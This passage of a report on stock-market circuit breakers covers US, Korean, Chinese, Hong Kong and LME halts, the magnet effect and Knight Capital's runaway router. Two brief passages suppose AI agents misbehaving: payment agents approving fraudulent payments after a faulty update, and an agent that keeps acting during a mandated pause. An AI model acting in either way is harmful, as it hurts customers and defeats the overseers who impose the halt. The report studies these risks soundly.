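These figures are consistent with a calming effect but do not establish one. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the market opening, when share prices usually move most erratically, so some of the later calm would probably have come without the halts.

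The World Federation of Exchanges reached a similar conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers compared trading before and after the halts for companies near the bottom of the S&P 500 and companies just outside it. On average, returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. This suggests that index membership made little difference, but comparing the groups cannot show what the halts did, because the halts stopped trading in both.

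In a less favourable result, the federation found that firms supplying liquidity were more reluctant to do so after market-wide halts than after halts in single shares. This may be because a firm can judge one company's troubles more easily than a fall in the whole market, though fear of another halt could have the same effect.

Both assessments come from the industry that runs the halts. The working group consisted of exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator, FINRA, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities and four other firms. The World Federation of Exchanges is the exchanges' trade association. Exchanges know the data better than anyone, but they have an interest in finding that their safeguards worked.

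*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reaches a more mixed conclusion. It uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. For example, if the gap between buying and selling prices widens by six cents for halted shares and by two cents for the comparison group, the estimated effect of the halt is a widening of four cents.

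By this method, the halts made share prices more volatile and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed. They also increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most. The study concludes that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilise the market. Greenwald and Stein would predict the extra buying. The early volatility is consistent with the working group's figures, since prices can swing for the first few minutes after a halt and still settle later in the morning.

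The circuit breaker stopped trading in every US share at once on 9 March 2020, so we can't observe how the market would have moved without a halt. Any comparison group that kept trading has to come from another day or another country, where the news was different. Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because halts begin when conditions are unusually bad, and such conditions tend to improve whether or not anyone intervenes.

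### Korea's eleven halts in 2026

South Korea has had far more experience with trading halts than the United States. On 6 November 2026 its exchange stopped trading in KOSPI shares at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after it opened. Technology shares had slumped in New York overnight because investors feared the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow the building of AI data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

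That article, from the Yonhap news agency, counted the halt as the tenth of the year, but it was the eleventh. Yonhap had counted the 13 July halt as the seventh in The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), then gave the next halt, on 28 July, the same number in the same newspaper, so its later totals were one too low. NewsTomato's Korean-language *KOSPI's 8% Plunge Triggers Circuit Breaker, the Eighth This Year* (2026) correctly counted the 28 July halt as the eighth. Yoon's *US "AI Shock" Devastates Korean Stocks* (2026), also in Korean, counted the 6 November halt as the eleventh.

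On 28 July, trading stopped at about 10:14 a.m. as investors sold chipmakers' shares, doubting that technology companies' heavy spending on AI would pay off. It stopped again at 12:31 p.m. on 29 July, and The Korea Times that day attributed the fall to the same doubts. The threshold is measured from the previous day's close, so the second halt required another 8% fall. The doubts had persisted overnight, a much longer pause than the 20 minutes set by the rules.

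Outcomes after a halt varied. On 23 June the exchange stopped trading at 2:33 p.m., when the KOSPI was down 8.07% (NewsTomato, *KOSPI's 8% Plunge Triggers Circuit Breaker, the Fourth This Year*, 2026). After the 20-minute halt and the ten-minute auction, less than half an hour of normal trading remained. The index closed down 9.99% (Metro Seoul, *"Black Tuesday" KOSPI Plunges 10%*, 2026). It climbed back to 9,000 over the next two days, then lost much of that gain on 26 June, when trading stopped again (Kim, *KOSPI Gives Back Its Gains in a Day*, 2026).

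On 15 October the index was down 8% when trading stopped and closed down 7.57% (Yoon, *KOSPI and KOSDAQ Close Down 7%*, 2026). Foreign investors sold a net 3.6 trillion won of KOSPI shares that day, while Korean institutions and individuals bought a net total of about 3 trillion won.

Trading was less orderly after the halt on 6 November. The order-gathering period ended at about 9:33, and the exchange activated a sidecar at about 9:34 to restrain program selling. At 9:48 the KOSPI was still down 7.79%. It closed down 6.02%, according to Yoon's *KOSPI Barely Holds 5,000 on "Black Friday"* (2026), as Korean institutions bought 1.7 trillion won more than they sold. Those purchases may show buyers returning after the halt, but the total covers the whole day, and the halt lasted only 20 minutes.

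Reports of later sharp falls mention sidecars but no twelfth halt. The index closed down 5.21% on 20 November (Yoon, *"Black Friday" KOSPI Closes in the 4,800s*, 2026). By late morning on 23 November it had fallen more than 5% again (Kwak, *KOSPI Plunges 5%, Losing the 4,600 Level*, 2026). On 4 December it closed down 5.01% (Yoon, *KOSPI Falls 5%, Back to the 5,200s*, 2026).

The KOSPI lost 47% of its value between its closes on 22 June and 20 November, despite eight halts. The halts were never meant to prevent a lasting decline, and the index might have fallen faster without them. But the Korean record offers little evidence that a market-wide halt ends a sell-off while its cause remains.

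### Missing buyers and lasting bad news

A pause can end a fall caused by a shortage of buyers. In May 2010 the futures price collapsed and almost fully recovered within 36 minutes, far too quickly for the outlook for American companies to have worsened and improved again. Investors still valued the contracts at close to the earlier price. Too few people were willing to buy at that moment, but buyers could return within seconds.

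When bad news causes the fall, investors have lowered their estimates of value, and a pause gives them no reason to raise them. On 9, 12 and 16 March 2020, most of the repricing had happened before the stock market opened. Futures had reached their overnight limit of 5%, and before the opening on 16 March the price of the index fund SPY ranged over about 10%, compared with an average of 0.66% on January mornings. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero the day before. The pandemic was still spreading when the stock market reopened after its halt, and President Trump's remark that the virus might not be under control until July or August started another fall that afternoon.

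The halt on 18 March is a useful check because it came in the middle of the day, after two hours of gradual decline. The MWCB Working Group found that in the five minutes from 12:50 p.m., shortly before the halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January levels for most groups of securities. This measure covers only the orders at those prices, and prices were moving more than usual. Even so, it suggests that buyers, unlike in 2010, were still willing to trade, though at lower and lower prices. The index fell further after the halt before it rallied.

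Most crashes mix the two causes. On 6 November 2026 the KOSPI opened 2.24% down, was more than 8% down three minutes later, and closed 6.02% down. The steep drop in those three minutes looks partly like a shortage of buyers, and some of it reversed by the close. But neither the part that reversed nor the part that remained can be attributed to one cause alone, because investors kept receiving news and changing their minds all day.

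Buyers can also stay away for longer than a pause lasts. On 20 November Han Ji-young, an analyst at Kiwoom Securities, told Yoon that the main problem was investors' weakening willingness to buy, because prices had kept falling even after good news. These investors had plenty of time to study the market, but they were losing confidence, and a 20-minute pause would not restore it. Foreign investors came back later, buying 6.7 trillion won more than they sold over the five trading days to 3 December. The KOSPI rose by about a fifth from its level on the morning of 23 November without another halt. Foreign investors became net sellers again on 4 December, after a report that OpenAI's revenue was well below its internal target.

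A pause alone may fix some failures of AI agents but not others. Suppose payment agents at several banks respond to a slow network by resending each payment, which slows the network further and leads to more resending. If the banks stop all the agents for ten minutes, the backlog clears, and the agents may work normally when they restart. Now suppose a faulty update has made the agents approve fraudulent payments. The agents will do so again as soon as they restart, however long the pause, unless someone has found and removed the update in the meantime.

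## How traders behave when they expect a halt

The Brady panel hoped that the prospect of a halt would make traders more cautious. Many economists fear that it instead makes traders rush to sell, a response called the magnet effect.

### Selling early to avoid being locked in

The usual explanation of the magnet effect comes from *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994). The traders in its model have no special information and trade for other reasons, such as raising cash. They can trade in two periods. Without a circuit breaker, they split their orders between the two, because small orders move the price less than large ones. When the price nears a halt threshold, a halt may prevent trading in the second period, so they trade more in the first.

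Suppose the market is down 5.5% and trading stops if the decline reaches 7%. A fund must sell $400 million of shares by the close. If it sold half now, the market would drop by another percentage point, and buyers would have an hour to arrive before the second sale. But the fund fears a halt, so it sells everything now. The market drops by two points, which triggers the halt, and the fund gets a worse price than it could have had by waiting to sell the second half.

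Subrahmanyam also considered a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller "satellite" market. Traders move their orders to the satellite, which makes prices steadier in the main market and less steady in the satellite. A regulator who watched only the main market could conclude that the rule was working.

Subrahmanyam later looked for ways to make halts harder to anticipate. According to *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020), Subrahmanyam's 1995 paper favoured halts at officials' discretion over automatic ones. The 1997 paper showed that well-informed traders might withdraw their orders near a threshold to avoid triggering a halt, leaving fewer orders for everyone else. It suggested adding some randomness so that traders could not time their withdrawal.

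### Why the threat of a halt lowers prices

Subrahmanyam's model assumes that traders need to sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains why investors would want to. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the steps of the explanation.

The model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast company dividends will grow. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. If the optimists value a share at $100, the pessimists value it at $90, and the optimists own 80% of the wealth, the price is $98.

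Now suppose a halt is about to close the market. An optimist who has borrowed could normally sell some shares if bad news arrived, but can't do so during a halt and might lose everything. The model's investors will not accept any risk of total ruin, so the optimists sell shares and repay their loans before the market closes. The pessimists then have nobody to lend to and must put all their wealth into shares. They will do this only at the price they consider fair, $90, so they alone set the price at the moment of the halt, even though they own just a fifth of the wealth.

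The price falls more when pessimists own less of the wealth. If they owned half, the price before the threat of a halt would be $95, and the threat would lower it by $5 instead of $8.

This also explains why prices swing more near the threshold. Suppose, to simplify, that a share trades at $98 if no halt is coming and $90 if one is certain. At a 10% chance of a halt, it trades at $97.20. If a small piece of bad news raises the chance to 40%, the price drops to $94.80, before counting the news's direct effect on dividends. The fall makes a halt even more likely. Trading also picks up as the optimists reduce their borrowing, and large falls become more likely than equally large rises.

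In the basic model, the market stays closed until the investors receive their final dividend. That is closer to a rule that ends trading for the day than to a 15-minute halt. A short halt should have a smaller effect because it gives a borrower much less time to be ruined.

The draft also found that a circuit breaker reduces the number of days with very large price ranges but increases the number with fairly large ones. A regulator who tests a proposed threshold on old price data will therefore underestimate how often the threshold will trip. The SEC's count of 13 days since 1962 that reached the 7% threshold has the same problem, because traders had no such threshold to anticipate for most of that time.

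### When a halt helps investors

The 2017 draft treated trading as a way to share risk and concluded that halts make investors worse off. A retired person shares risk, for example, by selling shares to a younger investor who has decades to recover from a crash. Both gain from the sale, and a halt prevents it.

The 2024 version reached a more balanced conclusion by allowing for irrational speculation, in which people trade on mistaken beliefs. An investor who borrows heavily because of a baseless tip is likely to lose money. The threat of a halt makes such borrowing riskier and may discourage it. The overall effect can be good or bad, depending on which kind of trading matters more. An exchange can't determine from an order why someone placed it.

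Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the group tested its predictions on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the nearest threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, large falls became more likely, and trading increased. These results fit the model, but a market that has just fallen 6% is likely to be volatile and busy whether or not a halt is near.

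### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's stock-market circuit breaker provided a test in January 2016. The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, had lost 45% between June and August 2015. According to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2015), the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) wanted the breaker to give a market dominated by small investors time to cool off.

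Under the new rule, a 5% move in the index from the previous day's close, up or down, stopped trading in shares and index futures for 15 minutes. A 7% move ended trading for the day, as did a 5% move from 2:45 p.m. onwards. The original proposal set the first halt at 30 minutes, but investors said this was too long. Some people in the market also saw little need for an index rule, because individual Chinese shares already had daily price limits.

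The rule took effect on 1 January. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7%. The market closed almost an hour and a half early, after losses that Taipei Times (2016) put at US$590 billion. Citigroup, Deutsche Bank and Nomura criticised the rule.

The next morning, the CSRC said the halt had helped to calm the market and that investors needed time to adjust (*CSRC Responds on Major Shareholders' Sales and the Circuit Breaker*, Science and Technology Daily, 2016). It also denied rumours that large shareholders would sell enormous numbers of shares once temporary limits on such sales expired on 8 January.

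On Thursday 7 January the index opened 1.66% down, its highest point of the day. It reached the 5% threshold at about 9:42 a.m., and trading stopped until 9:57. The index then took about two minutes to reach a 7% loss, according to Tang (2016) in Wenhui Bao, or one minute, according to the German broadcaster DW. By then the market had been open for about 15 minutes, not counting the halt.

Some trades still went through after the index crossed each threshold, because it took time to calculate the index, transmit it and carry out the halt. The index had fallen 5.38% by the first halt and 7.21% by the second. Almost 2,000 stocks finished at their daily lower limits. Tang wrote that traders had sold together because they feared being unable to sell later.

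That evening the CSRC suspended the rule. Its spokesman, Deng Ge, acknowledged a magnet effect, saying that some investors had traded early near the threshold and hastened the halt (Kankanews, 2016). He denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump, but said its "negative effect" outweighed the positive one (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). By then share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since the end of December (Bank of Finland, BOFIT *Weekly Review 1/2016*, 2016).

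The Shanghai Composite index rose 1.97% the next day (Li, *Regulator to manage IPO pace*, 2016). The suspension may not explain the rise, because the CSRC had also announced new restrictions on sales by large shareholders on 7 January, which gave investors another reason to stop selling. Some fund managers told the Chinese press that the real cause of the slump was the yuan's exchange rate.

### Measuring the rush to sell in China

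The final falls were quick. On 7 January the index took 12 minutes to go from 1.66% down to 5% down, then at most about two minutes of trading to reach 7%. Proving that traders were rushing to sell before the index reached the second threshold would require more detailed evidence, because sell orders may have built up during the halt, or traders may have become more pessimistic.

In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues compared index futures trading on the four days the rule was in force with the ten trading days before. On the two days when trading halted, they left out everything after the first halt, so their results concern the approach to the 5% threshold.

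The price did not fall more often as the index neared the threshold. Even when the index was closest to it, the price fell only about half the time. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly either, but sudden price jumps became more common and larger. Jumps occurred in 10 of 624 minutes under the rule (1.6%), compared with 13 of 2,700 minutes before it (0.48%), and their average size rose from 0.08% to 0.21%.

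For CSI 300 futures, each percentage point closer to the threshold raised the chance of a price jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points. Demand for immediate trades also rose, while the supply of waiting orders barely changed, so an urgent order was more likely to move the price sharply.

The researchers also examined a large index move at a time when China had no circuit breaker. The distance to the imaginary threshold then had no significant effect on jumps, which suggests that the rule itself mattered, and not just the falling market. But ten jumps is a very small sample, and the effect was not significant for one of the three futures contracts they studied.

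*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (Wong, Kong and Li, 2020) found a magnet effect in both the index and individual shares. A few shares rose to their daily upper limits while the market collapsed. By one measure, the pull of those limits unexpectedly increased sixfold when the index came within 3% of the halt threshold. Buyers may have feared that the whole market would close before they could get the shares.

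Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to news and added to volatility and speculation. Researchers disagree about the magnet effect, though. Sifat and Mohamad list a 2016 study by Hao that found none in intraday data from the same episode.

### Traders who slow down

Many European exchanges briefly interrupt trading in a share when the next trade would fall outside a set price range. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 of these interruptions on two major European venues. As the price neared the limit, trading activity, aggressiveness and volatility gradually declined. If traders had been rushing to trade before an interruption, they would have traded more, and more aggressively. Before interruptions caused by falling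 prices, price changes even began to reverse.

The sample is far larger than China's two days. The result held at different levels of high-frequency trading and whether or not the exchange disclosed its price limits. If traders were rushing to beat known limits, they should have rushed more when the limits were disclosed.

The World Federation of Exchanges also found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the US halts of March 2020. But three of the four halts came so soon after the market opened that traders had little time to react as prices approached the threshold, which weakens the finding as evidence against a magnet effect.

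Hui Chen, who helped develop the model of optimists and pessimists, also saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market neared those halts. But Chen drew a different conclusion from the federation's, telling Vereckey that the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

Some traders may hold back to keep the market open. Sifat and Mohamad describe a study by Brogaard and Roshak of the 2,000 largest US stocks before and after single-stock pauses began in 2010. The study found signs that well-informed traders avoided trading near the limit so as not to trigger it. Studies of US Treasury bond futures and some agricultural futures have found a mild "repellant effect", in which prices tend to move away from the threshold.

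Fast computerised traders also differ in how they behave. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Catching a falling knife* found that high-frequency firms as a group bought during falls that triggered halts, while large investment banks sold the most. Gillet, Ligot and Veryzhenko (2024), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Quality in High Frequency Markets*, found instead that high-frequency traders stopped acting as market makers and traded more aggressively in the direction of the price move, while slower traders helped to reverse it.

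### Why the findings differ

Of the 33 empirical studies in Sifat and Mohamad's survey, 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. This is weak evidence about market-wide halts, because most of the studies concern limits on individual shares or futures. Only three cover market-wide halts, and all but Hao's found the effect. Wong and colleagues found it in China. Goldstein and Kavajecz found it in New York in October 1997, when traders cancelled many large offers to buy in the nine minutes before the Dow neared its threshold.

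Differences between the rules explain some of the disagreement. A trader who doesn't sell before a European interruption can usually sell a few minutes later. In China, a trader who waited too long after the first halt could not sell until the next day. The two Chinese thresholds were also only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States and seven in Korea, so the first halt was a warning that the market might soon close. Analysts quoted by Fortune called the thresholds too low and too close together.

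A threshold can also be too close to the market's ordinary movements. Chen argued that China should have set a wider band than the United States because Chinese share prices are naturally more volatile. China's 5% threshold may have made traders worry about a halt even on days when prices were moving no more than usual.

Traders have less reason to rush if they can sell something similar elsewhere. Sifat and Mohamad suggest caution in comparing futures with shares for this reason, since futures often have close substitutes and show less evidence of a magnet effect. China's rule halted shares and share-index futures together, which removed an obvious alternative. The wide coverage that the Brady panel wanted may therefore have made the rush worse in China.

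In theory, traders can't race to beat a threshold they don't know, but it is less clear how much secrecy helps in practice. Clapham found no magnet effect with either public or undisclosed limits, so we can't tell from that study whether secrecy would have helped in China. Traders may also guess a hidden limit after seeing a few halts.

Whether a study finds a magnet effect also depends on its method. Jian and colleagues would have found none if they had measured only price direction and ordinary volatility. Many older studies used closing prices, which are little help in detecting a rush that lasts ten minutes. But the choice of data can't explain all the disagreement, since in Sifat and Mohamad's list, 14 of the 21 studies with intraday data found the effect, as did 7 of the 12 with daily data.

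Market-wide halts are also rare, which makes them hard to test reliably, as the UK Government's *Stock market circuit breakers* noted. The Chinese evidence makes a magnet effect plausible when a halt is long, broad and easy to trigger, but the European evidence gives good reason to doubt that short pauses in single shares usually cause one.

### Halting on volatility instead of price

If traders rush because the price is near a known halt level, an exchange could base the halt on something other than price. *Price dynamics with circuit breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2024) models a market in which investors' expectations of a halt affect the price. In the model, a price threshold attracted the price and raised volatility beforehand. A halt triggered by a set level of volatility reduced both effects.

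Suppose one share falls steadily from $100 to $93 over 70 minutes, while another starts at $100 and jumps between $98 and $102 every few seconds. A 7% price threshold halts trading only in the first share, and a suitable volatility threshold halts trading only in the second. Under the volatility rule, investors can sell the first share gradually without bringing a halt closer, so they have less reason to hurry.

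Traders who watched the volatility measure could still rush to sell as it rose, and their orders would raise it further. The rule would also miss a slow feedback spiral, much as LULD does, and small investors would find it harder to follow than one based on a percentage fall. Lera and colleagues present their design as a first step.

Chen also doubted that price alone was a good trigger and recommended looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading. Sifat and Mohamad describe an older proposal by Madhavan to switch the market from continuous trading to periodic auctions when the gap between buying and selling prices becomes too wide. Traders could still buy and sell, so they would fear the switch less than a halt.

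### Profiting from a halt

A trader could also try to cause a halt deliberately. To profit, the trader would need some idea of what prices would do afterwards, and halts may make this easier to predict. Winkelmann (2025) studied halts in E-mini futures that followed important news and found that prices settled further from their previous levels than the news seemed to justify. The halt itself appeared to act as extra news, perhaps because traders took it as a sign that the situation was serious.

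If this pattern is reliable, someone who expected a halt could sell before it and buy back at the exaggerated low. Someone with enough money might even push the price over the threshold. Winkelmann warned that simple, transparent rules could create harmful incentives, and *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) examines how such halts affect how prices absorb information. Their work identifies a possible motive for these trades but does not document a trader making them.

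Attempting this would be risky. The trader would have to sell a large amount at falling prices, and buyers might return during the halt and push the price back up. Other traders could also spot the plan and bet against it.

The traders in all these studies wanted to protect or increase their money, so a rule that changes their likely losses can change their behaviour. They could sell early, hold back or move to another market, but they could not trade in a closed one. Even on 7 January 2016, when China's circuit breaker failed to calm traders, trading stopped within about a minute of the market reaching each threshold. The evidence therefore concerns people who can anticipate a halt but must obey it, so it is a poor guide to how an AI agent would behave if it could keep acting during a pause.

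## Closing a whole market or cutting off one firm

A halt stops trading only in the markets it covers. If one exchange stops trading in a share and another does not, sellers can send their orders to the one still open, where the price can keep falling.

### When one exchange slows down alone

CME Group blamed the one-cent trades in Accenture during the 2010 crash on a rule that only the New York Stock Exchange used. The rule set liquidity replenishment points, price levels at which the exchange slowed trading in a share to give more buyers or sellers time to arrive. Soon after the crash, US regulators suggested as a working hypothesis that these slowdowns had made the crash worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. The CFTC and SEC (2010) asked a joint advisory committee to examine the differences between markets' rules.

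Suppose investors on the New York exchange are bidding about $40 a share for 10,000 shares of a company. On a smaller exchange, the only bids near that price are for 300 shares at $39.90 and 200 at $39. Normally, an order to sell 1,000 shares would be filled in New York at about $40 each. If New York slows down and the order goes to the smaller exchange, it uses up both bids, and the other 500 shares sell at whatever lower bids remain. In 2010 those could include stub quotes, absurdly low prices such as one cent that dealers posted only to meet a duty to quote something. The SEC banned stub quotes after that year's crash.

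### How US markets now stop together

Every US share exchange now has the same market-wide halt rule, as does FINRA, whose rules also cover brokers' off-exchange trades. Options exchanges must stop trading when share trading stops. The restart is coordinated too, because an exchange cannot resume trading in a share until it receives a new LULD price band, which in practice means waiting for the share's main exchange to reopen.

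In the halts of March 2020, some markets stopped trading slightly later than others. The MWCB Working Group reported that options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began, while CME Group let all its late futures trades stand. An investor who bought an option and sold a future to offset it just after a halt began could have been left with only the future.

Exchanges rehearse halts to find such problems. While preparing a 2019 test of reopening the morning after a 20% fall, they discovered that the main exchanges planned to do it in different ways. They agreed on standard procedures in March 2020 and tested them successfully that September.

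Futures were harder to align. Until October 2020, share-index futures could not trade more than 5% down overnight, but the index fund SPY could. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, reports that on three nights in March 2020 futures stuck at the limit while SPY kept falling, and the gap between them exceeded two percentage points. SPY's share of trading in the two products rose from about 4% to 20%. Each time the limit lifted, futures dropped to the level SPY had already reached. Optiver earns its money by trading, so it has an interest in keeping markets open, but these prices are strong evidence that the limit had only delayed the fall.

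On 12 October 2020 CME Group widened the overnight limit to 7% to match the Level 1 threshold for shares. But under the new overnight rules, a share can trade at least 20% below its closing price, so futures could again be stuck at their limit while shares keep falling.

Other markets are outside the US rules. Some American companies' shares also trade on foreign exchanges, and crypto platforms trade around the clock. Banks and funds make private contracts whose value depends on share prices. An investor who needs cash during a halt can sell something unrelated, such as bitcoin. These markets may be too small to absorb much of the selling, but they can still produce an alarming price that everyone sees before the main market reopens.

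### Hong Kong's four-day closure

Officials can also close a market at their discretion. They can consider why prices are moving and choose how long to stop trading, but they have to decide during a crisis.

Hong Kong's share index fell 11.1% on Monday 19 October 1987, before New York's record crash that day. At 8:30 the next morning, the committee that ran the city's stock exchange suspended trading for the rest of the week. It relied on its general authority to run the exchange and a specific power to stop trading in an emergency, according to the Securities and Futures Commission's *The Closure of the Stock Exchange of Hong Kong* (1988). The committee feared panic selling, bank runs and brokers running out of cash. It also had a backlog of more than 250,000 trades in which shares and money had yet to change hands. Government officials had doubted that the closure should last so long.

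The futures exchange closed for the same four days, and its problems grew. Investors who had bought index futures owed money after Monday's fall, and many abandoned their contracts. Brokers failed to pay HK$108 million of the HK$382 million due. The company that guaranteed the contracts had only about HK$22.5 million in capital and reserves.

The guarantor's failure could have caused a second wave of selling. Arbitrageurs held HK$5 billion to HK$6 billion of shares to offset the futures they had sold, and would have had to sell the shares if those futures became worthless. The government, brokers and banks arranged a HK$2 billion loan over the weekend, and the arbitrageurs promised not to dump their shares.

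When trading resumed on 26 October, the index fell 33% in a day. Part of that fall was a delayed response to a week of losses abroad, and Hong Kong prices would probably have fallen sharply even without the closure. The futures market was also badly run before the crash. But the closure kept investors from selling, and all but two of the companies running unit trusts (funds that pool small investors' money) suspended withdrawals. The guarantor eventually needed HK$1.795 billion of the loan, about 80 times its own resources.

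No other major financial centre suspended trading, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Brokers decry markets as a \`bad joke'*. The FCO's *Stock Exchange Closure* (1988), an official British assessment, concluded that the closure had damaged Hong Kong's image overseas. A review committee led by Ian Hay Davison found that insiders had treated the exchange as a private club. The closure may still have been an honest attempt to prevent a panic, but the brokers' financial interest in when trading stopped made their decision harder to trust.

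### The London Metal Exchange and nickel

The London Metal Exchange (LME) closed its nickel market in March 2022 because the price was rising too fast. Several companies held large short positions, meaning they had agreed to sell nickel later at a fixed price and would lose money if the market price rose. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed the price up, these companies had to provide more margin or buy nickel contracts to close their positions, and their buying pushed the price up further.

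On 7 March the price rose by about two-thirds. The exchange's managers considered stopping trading but decided that fears of sanctions on Russian nickel explained the rise. The table lists the next day's events in London time.

| Time on 8 March | Price per tonne or decision |
|---|---|
| 1:00 a.m. | Electronic trading opens below $50,000 |
| 4:49 a.m. | $60,000; staff switch off the price bands |
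| 5:44 a.m. | $70,000 |
| 6:08 a.m. | $101,365, the peak |
| 6:33 a.m. | $80,010 |
| 7:30 a.m. | Executives meet and confirm the suspension |
| 8:15 a.m. | Nickel trading stops |
| 12:05 p.m. | The exchange announces that it is cancelling the day's trades |

The bands rejected orders at prices too far from the market, much as LULD does. The staff on duty in Hong Kong saw the bands mainly as protection against typing errors and faulty algorithms. When traders complained that the bands were blocking genuine orders, the staff widened them and then switched them off. They had no training or instructions to consult senior managers first, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025). The executives who closed the market did not learn until about 9 March that the bands had been off for more than three hours.

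The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the exchange £9.2 million. It found that the staff's changes to the bands let the price rise much faster than it otherwise would have, but it did not determine whether working bands would have prevented the disorder (law firm Clifford Chance, *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses*, 2025). The exchange later introduced a daily price limit of 15%, which restricts trading without anyone having to judge why the price is moving.

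Matthew Chamberlain, chief executive of the London Metal Exchange, closed the market because he could find no event that explained the new price rise. In *Elliott Associates v The London Metal Exchange*, the High Court judges Swift and Bright (2023) noted that no rule defined an "orderly" market and that nobody had proposed a percentage that would separate orderly from disorderly trading. Without a set threshold, managers could treat similar price rises differently on 7 and 8 March, and trading did not stop until two hours after the peak.

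### The cancelled trades

Stopping trading at 8:15 did not undo the trades already made. At the morning's prices, members would have owed the exchange's clearinghouse about $19.75 billion more in margin by 9:00. Its staff expected at least five members to default.

Executives considered letting the trades stand but calculating margin from the previous day's price. The clearinghouse refused, because it might then hold too little money to cover a default. The executives also considered changing the trades' prices, but the parties might never have agreed to trade at the new prices. Chamberlain decided to cancel the trades. Nobody at the meeting could identify when the market had become disorderly, so he cancelled every nickel trade since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

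This protected members with short positions at the expense of people who had sold at high prices. A trader who had bought nickel at $30,000 a tonne and sold it that morning at $80,000 lost a gain of $50,000 a tonne. The trader got the contract back but could not sell it on the exchange until the market reopened on 16 March. If exchanges often cancelled trades, traders would have less reason to sell during a price spike, when sellers are most needed.

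The investment firm Elliott Associates said it had lost $456 million in profits, and the trading firm Jane Street said it had lost $15 million. They accepted the suspension but challenged the cancellation, arguing that the exchange had exceeded its powers, had heard from members facing default but not from the traders who would lose profits, and had acted irrationally.

The High Court rejected both claims in November 2023, and Elliott lost its appeal in October 2024. The appeal judges agreed with Elliott that its expected contracts counted as possessions under human rights law, but found the cancellation fair and proportionate, according to *Court of Appeal rejects $12 billion challenge to London Metal Exchange* (2024) by Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented the exchange. Judge Stephen Males called the price move "a once in a generation event," as reported in Mining Weekly's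 *Hedge fund Elliott loses appeal against dismissal of LME nickel lawsuit*. The Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal in January 2025, and three other groups of claimants dropped their cases, according to the LME's *Judicial review*.

The rulings settled that the exchange had the power to cancel the trades. They did not settle whether cancelling them was wise.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

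When a failure begins at a single firm, closing the market is unnecessary if someone can stop that firm. The American broker Knight Capital handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. It used a router, a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed on 1 August 2012.

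Knight had installed new software on the router in the preceding days. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and that server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once activated the old code. When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran the old code.

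That code had relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer had all the shares requested. Knight moved the counter to another part of the system in 2005 and did not retest the old code. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the server could now buy 100 and then keep buying 100 more indefinitely.

In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

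Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the disabled old code, but nobody acted on them. After it opened, employees tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run the old code too, and the bad orders multiplied.

The market-wide circuit breaker did not stop this because the US market was not collapsing. Knight was buying some shares and selling others in similar amounts, so its effects on an index partly cancelled out. But in 37 of the stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of trading. Pausing one stock would have left Knight trading the other 153, and the faulty server could have resumed its orders in that stock when the pause ended.

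### Controls on a single firm

The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, nearly two years before Knight's failure. It requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have systems that check orders before sending them and block those that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have unreasonable prices or sizes, or that appear to be duplicates. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

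Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected that limit to the system that sent orders. Knight added an average of almost $2.5 million of positions a second that morning. At that pace, an automatic limit of $2 million would have stopped it in about a second, and a limit of $100 million in less than a minute. Knight relied instead on employees watching a screen, which did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

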